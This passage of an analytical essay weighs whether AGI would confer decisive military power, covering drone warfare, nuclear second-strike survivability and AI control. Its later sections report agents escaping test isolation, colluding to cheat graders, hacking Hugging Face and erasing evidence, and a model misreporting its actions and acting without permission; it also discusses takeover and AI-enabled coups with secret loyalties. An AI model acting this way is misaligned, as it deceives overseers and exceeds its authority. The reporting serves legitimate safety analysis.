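Shahed drones were harder to counter. Ukraine was shooting some of them down with machine guns and missiles within weeks, but it needed almost three years to develop and mass-produce a cheap interceptor. Meanwhile, Russia flew the Shaheds higher, out of machine-gun range, and sent unarmed decoys with them.

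A weapon can do enormous damage even after the enemy has partly countered it. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Yet small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Ukraine made up for the failures by building millions of drones.

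Ukraine and Russia had similar technology, and both bought many of their parts from China. Their experience is therefore good evidence of how fast near-equals can respond to each other, but much weaker evidence of how fast rivals could respond to a state whose weapons are decades ahead. Russian engineers knew how a satellite-guided shell worked, but they might have needed far longer to understand one that used unfamiliar physics.

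### Hiding, finding and numbers

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six RAND colleagues advise the US military to use AI for mass and deception, among other things.

The study uses Lanchester's square law, an equation from the First World War, to weigh quantity against quality. If every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* (2026) gives the example of 300 autonomous jets fighting 950 cheap drones. If each jet is nine times as effective as a drone, the jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones win with 950², or 902,500.

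The study gets the figure of nine from Germany's Me 262, which it estimates was nine times as lethal as the American P-51. It suggests this is about the largest advantage in quality a state can expect over a sophisticated rival. It also estimates that a state could buy 4.7 robotic fighters for the price of one of China's crewed J-20s, so each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective as a robot to make up for the difference in numbers.

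Advocates of the AGI argument would dispute the limit of nine, since they expect a far wider gap than that between the Me 262 and the P-51. Numbers also matter less in some real battles than the square law implies. If the jets could fight the drones a few at a time, they might need only a ninth of the drones' numbers, and 300 jets would easily beat 950 drones. If numbers do matter as much as the square law implies, China may benefit because it has the larger industrial base, even if the United States has better AI.

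Many analysts expect sensors to defeat efforts to hide forces. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes Christian Brose of the weapons company Anduril, who foresaw "a world that is becoming one giant sensor", where hiding might be impossible. The RAND study casts doubt on this because AI can also run a deception campaign, using what the study calls "fog of war machines". According to ScienceBlog, such a system would direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite was overhead, and sometimes reveal real units to confuse the enemy further.

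Cheap decoys could work even against excellent sensors. Suppose an army hides 100 real launchers among 900 decoys, and the enemy's AI identifies each object correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will pick out 95 launchers and 45 decoys, so about two-thirds of its targets will be real. With 9,900 decoys, it will still pick out 95 launchers but also 495 decoys, so only about one target in six will be real, and the enemy could waste most of its missiles. Better sensors could reverse this result. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the enemy would pick out nearly all the launchers and only about ten of the 9,900 decoys, so the hider would need more realistic decoys as well as more of them.

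### When countering fails

Some counters cost more than the weapons they stop. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, over a hundred times the $35,000 often quoted for a Shahed drone, so Ukraine would have gone bankrupt trying to stop every Shahed with Patriots. Interceptor drones reversed this imbalance because they cost a few thousand dollars each.

Other counters arrive too late. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so attackers could use the fixes to locate the flaws. The RAND study offers a more hopeful view of the long run, because AI could help programmers write code with fewer flaws. Armed forces would still have to replace a great deal of old software.

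A leader with AGI might also introduce new kinds of weapons faster than its rival could counter them. If the leader fields *r* new kinds a year and the rival takes *T* years to counter each one, about *r* × *T* of them will have no counter at any time. With four new kinds a year and six months to counter each, that number is two. If AI let the leader field 40 a year, 20 would have no counter, and the rival might not survive that many at once. If the rival's own AI also cut its response time to a tenth, the number would return to two. A rival with a slightly older model might respond that fast when the counter is jamming software, but probably not when it is an interceptor that needs new factories.

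The leader also has to hurry, because using a weapon usually reveals how it works. If the leader attacks with only a few of the weapons, as Britain did with its first tanks in 1916, its rival can start work on a counter while the leader is still building the rest.

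## Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

The hardest test of the claim that AGI would be decisive is whether it could overcome a secure second strike, which is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A leader in AI could improve most new weapons between one battle and the next, but an attack on a rival's nuclear forces would have to work the first time, because any nuclear weapons that survived could destroy the leader's cities within an hour. An air force that shot down 97 per cent of its enemy's aircraft would have won the air war, but a nuclear attack that destroyed 97 per cent of a rival's nuclear weapons could still leave enough to destroy several of the attacker's cities.

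States protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. Sam Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States has no such trucks because Americans would object to nuclear weapons on their roads.

### How nuclear weapons changed great-power war

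Fearon's chapter for Kreps and colleagues starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's point, made in the 1960s, that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces, and therefore on its population, economy and allies. Now a government losing on the battlefield can still threaten the winner's cities, so Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction of risk, which the side that cares more can win.

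Fearon's main example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's and 2 per cent of China's, so before the nuclear age it would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined major power. He argues that with nuclear weapons it can now deter an invasion by itself. Winter-Levy adds that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times larger than North Korea's, yet the two countries have little influence over the issues North Korea's leaders care about most.

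North Korea is an imperfect test of nuclear deterrence. Nobody invaded it between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006 either, partly because China was its ally and it could bombard Seoul with conventional artillery. Nuclear weapons have probably made the country safer, but it's hard to say by how much.

If Fearon is right, economic growth from AGI would bring less military power than Aschenbrenner expects. A country could become ten times richer and still risk its own cities by invading a nuclear-armed rival.

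Nuclear deterrence has never protected everything a nuclear power cares about. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans didn't care enough about Ukraine to risk a Russian nuclear strike. In proxy wars, where nuclear powers back opposite sides, the side with stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win. If AGI gave a state this advantage, it might start more proxy wars. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still defend its own territory but might have to accept Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

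### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to overcome a second strike: destroying the whole arsenal, cutting leaders off from their weapons, and intercepting whatever they fire. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner relies on the first and third, using better sensors, mouse-sized sabotage drones and mass-produced interceptors. He also suggests that new science might let a state remotely disable all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. He doesn't explain how the drones would cross a continent or board a submarine at sea, so his case depends mostly on the sensors and interceptors.

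In June 2026 Pimpale described the engineering in more detail. He lists six requirements an attacker would have to meet at the same time, and thinks AI could make most of them much easier to meet.

1. Prevent launch on warning. A state may fire its missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack, before anything lands. Missiles on low, flat paths from submarines near the coast could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and hacking might confuse or delay the warning.
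2. Find and destroy submarines. In certain conditions, satellite radar can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Lasers on satellites might find submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them.
3. Find and destroy mobile launchers. The same radar satellites could search for them through cloud and darkness.
4. Destroy every silo. An attacker already knows where the silos are, but it needs almost a direct hit on each one.
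5. Intercept the missiles that survive. Pimpale proposes putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States abandoned after the 1980s because of its cost.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept these requirements out of reach. If AI changed the cost-exchange ratio in the attacker's favour by the mid-2030s, a state could pursue several of these projects at once. He assumes only AI that can do most programming and office work and much of engineering, not superintelligence.

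According to Pimpale's longer study, the easiest attack would come without warning in peacetime, when most submarines are in port, launchers are at their bases and bombers are on their airfields. The attacker would only have to find the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the rival's leaders could respond. Pimpale thinks a response would take them at least 15 minutes. He estimates that a state could prepare such an attack within two to five years of gaining a large enough lead in AI.

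He also notes that some American officials thought they were close to this ability in the 1980s. A secret 1983 government study found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The US Navy was also good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy agrees that the Soviet Union was vulnerable for a time, but doesn't think the United States ever came close to being able to destroy its whole arsenal.

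The small warheads that would spare civilians would also make moving targets harder to destroy. Winter-Levy explains that most public studies of mobile launchers assume the attacker would bombard the whole area around each launcher with nuclear weapons. A small warhead would have to land almost exactly on the launcher, so Pimpale's less deadly attack depends on near-perfect tracking.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

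Submarines are generally the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Low-frequency sound travels furthest, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field.

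Winter-Levy doubts this would be enough. Searching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and most can't travel far or communicate secretly over long distances. A defender could play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers to create false targets. Russia and China also keep most of their missile submarines close to home, where they can protect the submarines and sabotage foreign sensors. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

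Mobile missile launchers would be easier for AI to find. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and radio signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search them all. China parades some of its launchers through Beijing, so developers have pictures to train the AI on.

But the attacker also has to hit the launcher before it drives away. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that the attacker must pass the location to its forces and wait for their weapons to arrive. Suppose a launcher can travel in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour. Ten minutes after the last sighting, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area would be about 2,800 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed would make the area four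 times as large, which is why Winter-Levy counts faster driving as a countermeasure. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so the attacker would have less ground to cover. If the attacker could track the launcher continuously until impact, it would not have to search at all.

Defenders can interrupt the tracking cheaply with tunnels, decoy launchers and nets over roads. In a crisis they could also shoot down satellites, although an enemy might take that as the start of a nuclear war.

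### Command systems

An attacker might try to block the order to retaliate instead of destroying the weapons. Lalwani says that the United States controls its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command centres. Some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground that might survive even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI wouldn't help an attacker much against these bunkers, since the difficulty is getting through the rock above them.

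Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command systems. Even briefly delaying a launch order could help the attacker destroy missiles before they were fired. However, nuclear powers use separate networks with different software, and some equipment has no digital parts. If the defender discovered an intrusion, the war could start early.

Killing the leaders might not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The letter may contain an order to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it was ever fully in service.

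### Missile defence and other ways to deliver a bomb

An attacker with good missile defence could tolerate some failures in a first strike. According to Pimpale, the United States currently has 44 interceptors for use against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If misses were independent, firing four at each missile would stop it about 96 per cent of the time. The United States would then run out of interceptors after 11 missiles, and the chance that at least one of the 11 got through would be more than a third.

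His longer study envisages thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. At any moment, most of the space-based ones would be over the wrong part of the Earth. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile while its engines were still burning. At that rate, 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one place. Stopping missiles with faster-burning engines would take many times more interceptors per missile. A defence on that scale might stop the missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but not hundreds of missiles.

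Fearon argues that even a perfect missile defence wouldn't make a country safe, because missiles aren't the only way to deliver a bomb. A state could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's cities or release underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defence after the United States left the treaty in 2002 that limited such systems.

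Fearon cites Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields, which used drones hidden inside Russia, as evidence that smuggling can work. But the targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so the attack also supports Aschenbrenner's idea that small drones could destroy part of a nuclear force on the ground.

### A plan that nobody can test

The attacker would have to overcome all these obstacles within minutes and without a full rehearsal, so Fearon thinks AGI couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success. If machines replaced the people involved, there would be more hardware and software that might fail.

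Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist thinks an attacker would have to combine so much incomplete information from different sensors that the problem may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers. Decoys could make it harder still. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Geist also thinks AI-run deception could allow deterrence to hold.

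Winter-Levy isn't sure that finding the launchers is as intractable as Geist claims. An approximate answer might be enough, since an attacker that can recognise nearly all the launchers doesn't need to identify every truck in China. But the defender can choose hiding places and decoys that make the launchers harder to recognise. Geist's argument therefore gives reason to doubt that a perfect strike is possible, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible.

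### How many weapons would survive

If a rival has 100 launchers and an attacker has the same independent chance *p* of destroying each one, the attacker will destroy all of them with probability *p*¹⁰⁰, and an average of 100 × (1 − *p*) will survive.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no more than two survive |
|---|---|---|---|
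| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 97% | 3 | 5% | 42% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | more than 99.9% |

At 97 per cent reliability, three launchers survive on average, and the attacker has only a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Advocates can therefore point out that a fairly small improvement in reliability might turn an attack that would almost certainly fail into one that would probably succeed. Critics can reply that even a 90 per cent chance of success leaves one chance in ten of nuclear retaliation, and that nobody could measure the difference between 97 and 99.9 per cent without carrying out the attack.

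The assumption of independence is doubtful because one mistake can affect many launchers. The AI might have learned to recognise a paint or heat pattern that the defender secretly changes, or every attacking missile might contain the same faulty part. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the plan is sound and destroys each launcher with 99.9 per cent probability, and a 5 per cent chance that a hidden flaw cuts that probability to 42 per cent. The average is still 97 per cent, with three survivors. But the attacker now has about an 86 per cent chance of destroying everything, and a 5 per cent chance of facing around 58 launchers. Assuming independence can therefore understate the chance of complete success and hide the risk of a catastrophic failure.

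Missile defence also changes the result. In the earlier independent case at 97 per cent, if each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the defence stops 90 per cent of the warheads, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 95 per cent to about 26 per cent. This defence would be far less adequate if the attacker missed a submarine. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, of which about 20 would get through.

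The number of surviving weapons needed to deter an attack is partly a political question. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics who study the subject think an attacker gains little by destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal when the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate it. Advocates of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, think there is an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also argue that a country's threats to escalate are more believable if it can limit the damage it would suffer.

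Losing even two cities would far outweigh what a government could gain from most disputes with other governments. A government might accept that loss if it expected to lose everything otherwise, and Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments, or those already at war, may tolerate more damage. The amount of destruction needed to deter an attacker therefore depends on what the attacker hopes to gain or avoid.

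### Whether a weaker state could keep up

A state whose second-strike forces were becoming less secure would try to make them secure again. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether the state leading in AI turns its progress into military advantage faster than its rival adapts. If it does, the rival may be vulnerable for a time, even if it could eventually recover.

The simplest response is to build more launchers. To have *s* left on average after an attack that destroys each one with probability *p*, a state needs *s* ÷ (1 − *p*) of them. To keep ten, it would need about 330 launchers if *p* were 97 per cent, but 10,000 if *p* were 99.9 per cent. A large country could probably build 330, but 10,000 would be far too expensive, so it would need other kinds of weapon or better places to hide its launchers.

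Some useful measures need little new technology. Keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers on the road would thwart much of the peacetime surprise attack that Pimpale describes, though crews and vehicles would wear out faster. Fearon passes on Andrew Lim's suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow. Lake Qinghai is a poor choice because it is only about 30 metres deep, and the laser satellites in Pimpale's scenario might see to the bottom.

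Goldstein and Salib doubt that AGI could easily neutralise nuclear arsenals, partly because the weapons use old, simple technology that attackers can't hack directly. Worried governments could let more people order a launch, in case drones killed the president. They could also build systems that fired automatically unless someone regularly sent a coded message. In the most extreme case, a weaker state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could prevent. However, in climate models, nuclear winter is caused mainly by soot from burning cities, so bombs exploding in a remote place might cool the climate much less than Goldstein and Salib suppose.

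The leader would keep improving its weapons too. Pimpale expects an attacker with better AI to overcome countermeasures faster than the defender can invent them. He is most convincing about problems that software can solve, such as recognising decoys in satellite images. A state could make that sort of progress without its rival noticing, as Winter-Levy concedes. But putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit would take years of rocket launches in plain view. The US government estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this generous. Pimpale suggests that a state might disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as data centres, though he accepts that spies could expose the plan.

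Whether deterrence would survive depends largely on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use each year of uncertainty to strengthen its forces. Russia has a far larger arsenal but little AI of its own, and the essay predicts that it will become economically obsolete and vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union did. According to the essay, smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed to a disarming strike. It argues that nuclear weapons only "buy time", which is useless to a state that can't develop or obtain advanced AI.

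North Korea's government has survived decades of poverty and isolation, which counts against the economic part of this argument. The technical part is stronger. A country with a few dozen launchers and no advanced AI would have much more trouble responding to new sensors than China would, and its stronger rivals might be able to intercept any missiles it had left. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore more plausible against North Korea or Pakistan than against China, the rival he has in mind.

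### What governments might do out of fear

Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the AGI race won't rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, they argue, governments will take dangerous steps to save it, whoever is ahead. They consider neither outcome good for those who hope to win. The dangerous steps could begin long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submerged submarines reliably could undermine a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

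Larger arsenals are the most predictable result, since states already develop new nuclear weapons, such as Poseidon, in response to threats that may never materialise. They would cost a great deal and increase distrust, but could also make a first strike less attractive. Faster launch procedures are more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a fault. A government with only ten minutes to respond might leave less room for such judgement. Even a small annual risk adds up if governments stay frightened for decades. Nobody knows the real figures, but if the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance over 20 years would rise from about 2 to about 18 per cent.

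Fearon doubts that better prospects for a first strike would lead a government to plan a nuclear attack in cold blood. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Suppose Chinese leaders believed that an American attack would leave them with three launchers, while firing first would let them use all 100. They would still have strong reasons to wait, since firing first would guarantee a war that might not otherwise happen. But waiting would look less sensible as they became more certain that an attack was coming.

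*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that states more confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems. On this view, weaker nuclear powers such as North Korea and Pakistan have the most reason to automate. The evidence is still thin, because armed forces have only begun to use modern AI in these systems. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, nuclear-armed states have not yet held sustained discussions about how to implement or enforce this principle. A government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war would have a strong incentive to interpret the promise loosely.

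## Whether a state would control the system it built

A government that used AI to plan a first strike, or to run the drones, hacking tools and robot factories that are supposed to make AGI decisive, would be relying on the AI to follow orders. The argument therefore depends on the state that wins the race controlling what it has built. If the state doesn't control the AI, the AI holds the new military power, and that state may be no safer than the ones it beat.

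Researchers try to keep command of an AI through alignment and control. Alignment means giving the system goals that match those of the people it works for. Control means being able to limit or stop the system whatever its goals are.

### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark makes this objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, replying to Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority. His argument has three premises.

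1. Companies are closer to building AGI than anyone is to knowing how to align or control it.
2. If the West races to build AGI, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.
3. AI that is smarter than people and that nobody controls would probably take power from every government, including the one that built it.

He concludes that this is a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, while here both sides lose if either one finishes.

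Tegmark, whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, gave several reasons for the first premise. Most alignment work at the time consisted of training language models not to say harmful things, which he compared to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Researchers could not properly measure or even define a model's goals. He expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun.

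He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He argues that a company is lying if it says it has one but must keep it from competitors, because even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner's AI stays under control. But a company might keep a good alignment method secret because it also improved its products. Human feedback, for example, is a training method that came partly out of safety research and helped make ChatGPT useful.

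Brundage supports the second premise. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he says competition already leads AI companies to neglect safety and security, and the consequences will get worse as the models improve. Kreps sees more danger in a long period when governments can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI. She thinks a faster and more open race might make governments less likely to miscalculate. But her argument is about war between states, and a fast race that both sides understood could still leave researchers too little time to make the AI safe.

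### Which premise his opponents reject

Aschenbrenner and Amodei agree with Tegmark that a superintelligence could take over, but disagree with him about whether people can prevent it. Aschenbrenner thinks control is an unsolved but solvable problem. He expects researchers to align systems somewhat more capable than themselves, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Those systems would then do most of the work of aligning their successors, while the laboratory kept them on isolated computers and watched them closely. He also thinks a large lead would leave time to slow down if this work ran into trouble.

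Narayanan and Kapoor reject a sudden superintelligence because they expect AI to spread gradually and stay under human control. A few people accept all three premises but don't mind the outcome. Tegmark's example is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who has asked why the smartest beings shouldn't become powerful.

People who worry about AI are therefore on both sides of the division. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Tegmark's later observation that people who work on AI safety have split into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely".

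Someone who accepts the three premises might still want to race if China would build AGI anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing control is 50 per cent if both countries race and 30 per cent if China builds AGI alone and takes more care. Suppose also that each country is equally likely to win a race in which the AI stays under control. If the United States stayed out, it would cut the risk of losing control by 20 percentage points but raise the chance of a Chinese victory from 25 to 70 per cent. Staying out would be better only if Americans thought losing control was more than 2.25 times as bad as a Chinese victory. A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the main dispute was over how losing control compares with permanent authoritarian rule.

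If both countries stayed out, neither disaster would happen. Tegmark thinks they could, because each government has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building something it can't control. Aschenbrenner thinks any agreement to stay out would collapse, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got around the isolation, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

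OpenAI invited the research nonprofit METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests, some of which were impossible to pass honestly. They looked for ways to fool the automated grader, and attacking Hugging Face became part of that effort. In their messages, some agents described "sacrificing" themselves for the group. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that around 700 agents took part in the attack itself and that agents tried to hide or erase the evidence.

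The investigators had too much data to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They didn't notice any lies from it but weren't confident they would have caught them. An armed force with millions of AI agents would have the same problem, because only other AI could check so much activity in time.

Other companies have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Anthropic reported agents escaping their test environments, and that METR had already documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies.

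In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

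GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of deception than Tegmark had in 2024. A commenter on his essay objected that some of the systems he cited came from developers who hadn't tried to prevent deception, and that other examples were tests of what a model could do. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra against its own alignment standards, and the model fell short.

These failures would be serious in an armed force. Commanders want a drone that has lost radio contact to keep pursuing its mission, but they also need it to stay within the limits they set. An AI told to disable a rival's air-defence network might break into a connected nuclear warning system because that was the easiest route, and the rival could take this for the start of a nuclear attack. If the AI then reported that it had touched only the air defences, its own government wouldn't know why the rival was preparing to fire.

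Rare failures also add up in a very large force. Tegmark notes that regulators require jet engines to fail less than once in a million hours. If AI agents went beyond their orders that rarely, a force running a million of them would still have about one such failure an hour. Most would probably be harmless. But the agents at Hugging Face acted together, so a military couldn't assume that failures would happen one at a time.

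It is much less clear what the incidents imply about superintelligence. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and neither OpenAI nor METR reported that the agents were trying to take over a country. OpenAI had also weakened the agents' safeguards. People were able to investigate afterwards, and OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in tests before release. Advocates can reasonably argue this is how engineers learn to make a technology reliable.

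The incidents count against the part of Aschenbrenner's reply that relies on isolating the computers, since models far short of superintelligence escaped from OpenAI's isolated computers. Better isolation might have held them. But learning from failures works only while people can detect a failure and survive it, and a more capable AI might pass the tests and misbehave later. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though this was an impression rather than a measurement.

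### Whether a lead would buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner writes that having a two-year lead rather than a two-month lead "could easily make all the difference". With two months, he expects the United States to rush through its intelligence explosion for fear of China's, with no chance to slow down for important decisions. With two years, it could stop for six months or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer.

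After a six-month pause to work on safety, a country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead, while a country with a two-month lead would be four months behind. Moving half of its computing power to safety research instead might shrink a country's lead more slowly. If this halved the speed of its other research, it would lose six months of its lead over a year. A country with several times its rival's computing power might be able to do this without losing any of its lead.

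The current American lead over China is only about four to nine months. After a six-month pause, the United States would be between two months behind and three months ahead, and it wouldn't know where in that range it stood. A cautious president would plan for being two months behind and might decide not to pause.

The leading state would need the same lead both to maintain military superiority and to allow time for safety work. If weapons research ran at ten times the normal pace, as Aschenbrenner imagines, a six-month pause would reduce the state's advantage in weapons by about five years of research at the normal pace. The more decisive officials believed AGI to be, the more they would resist pausing. They would also struggle to decide when to end a pause, because no test can yet show that a superintelligence is safe.

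No single American decision-maker controls the country's lead over China. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at hacking within about a month. If Anthropic stopped work for six months, OpenAI would overtake it long before any Chinese company did. American companies could use the national lead for safety only if they agreed to slow down together or the government made them.

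Past behaviour gives both sides some support. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building the atomic bomb that the United States had feared, but the American project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because the German threat had gone. The comparison with artificial general intelligence is imperfect, because the United States was still fighting Japan and the bomb could not escape its builders' control.

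AI companies showed more restraint in 2026. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and, NDTV Profit reported, paused training some of its most capable models while it strengthened their safeguards. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. So competition does not rule out caution. But Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. A secret military system might never have to meet that standard, and its developers could start using it as soon as it worked.

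### Who within the state would be in control

Even an AI that always obeyed orders might take them from someone other than the lawful government. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy, and describe three ways this could happen.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into its systems. For instance, military robots might pass every security test and then turn on the government once the army had deployed them. A few people with sole access to the best AI for hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design might also use it to gain enough power to take over.

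Coups normally need the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and their attempt collapsed after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Robots built to obey would have stormed it. Aschenbrenner says dictators with such robots would no longer need to fear a coup or a popular revolt. He worries mainly about the Chinese Communist Party and trusts the American constitution to restrain American leaders. But the constitution also depends on officials and soldiers who are willing to disobey an illegal order.

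A nation therefore wins the race only if its engineers make the AI obey and its institutions make sure that it obeys the right people. Success at the first makes the second more important, because a perfectly obedient army is most dangerous when the wrong people command it. The United States could gain a decisive advantage over China while most Americans lost any say in how their rulers used it. Aschenbrenner suggests that once the United States is certain to win, it should promise not to interfere in China's affairs. But Chinese leaders would have to consider that whoever had seized power in Washington might not keep that promise.

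A coup could also cause the loss of control that Tegmark fears. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If its goals differed from theirs, it could take power for itself.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the best models, and buying AI for critical government systems from more than one supplier. These measures would make it harder for anyone to take over, but they would conflict with other parts of the plan to win the race. Wider access would give Chinese spies more chances to steal the models. A single national project could slow down for safety without an American competitor overtaking it, but it would put the most powerful AI in the country under the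 control of a few people.

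## Proposals for a crash national programme

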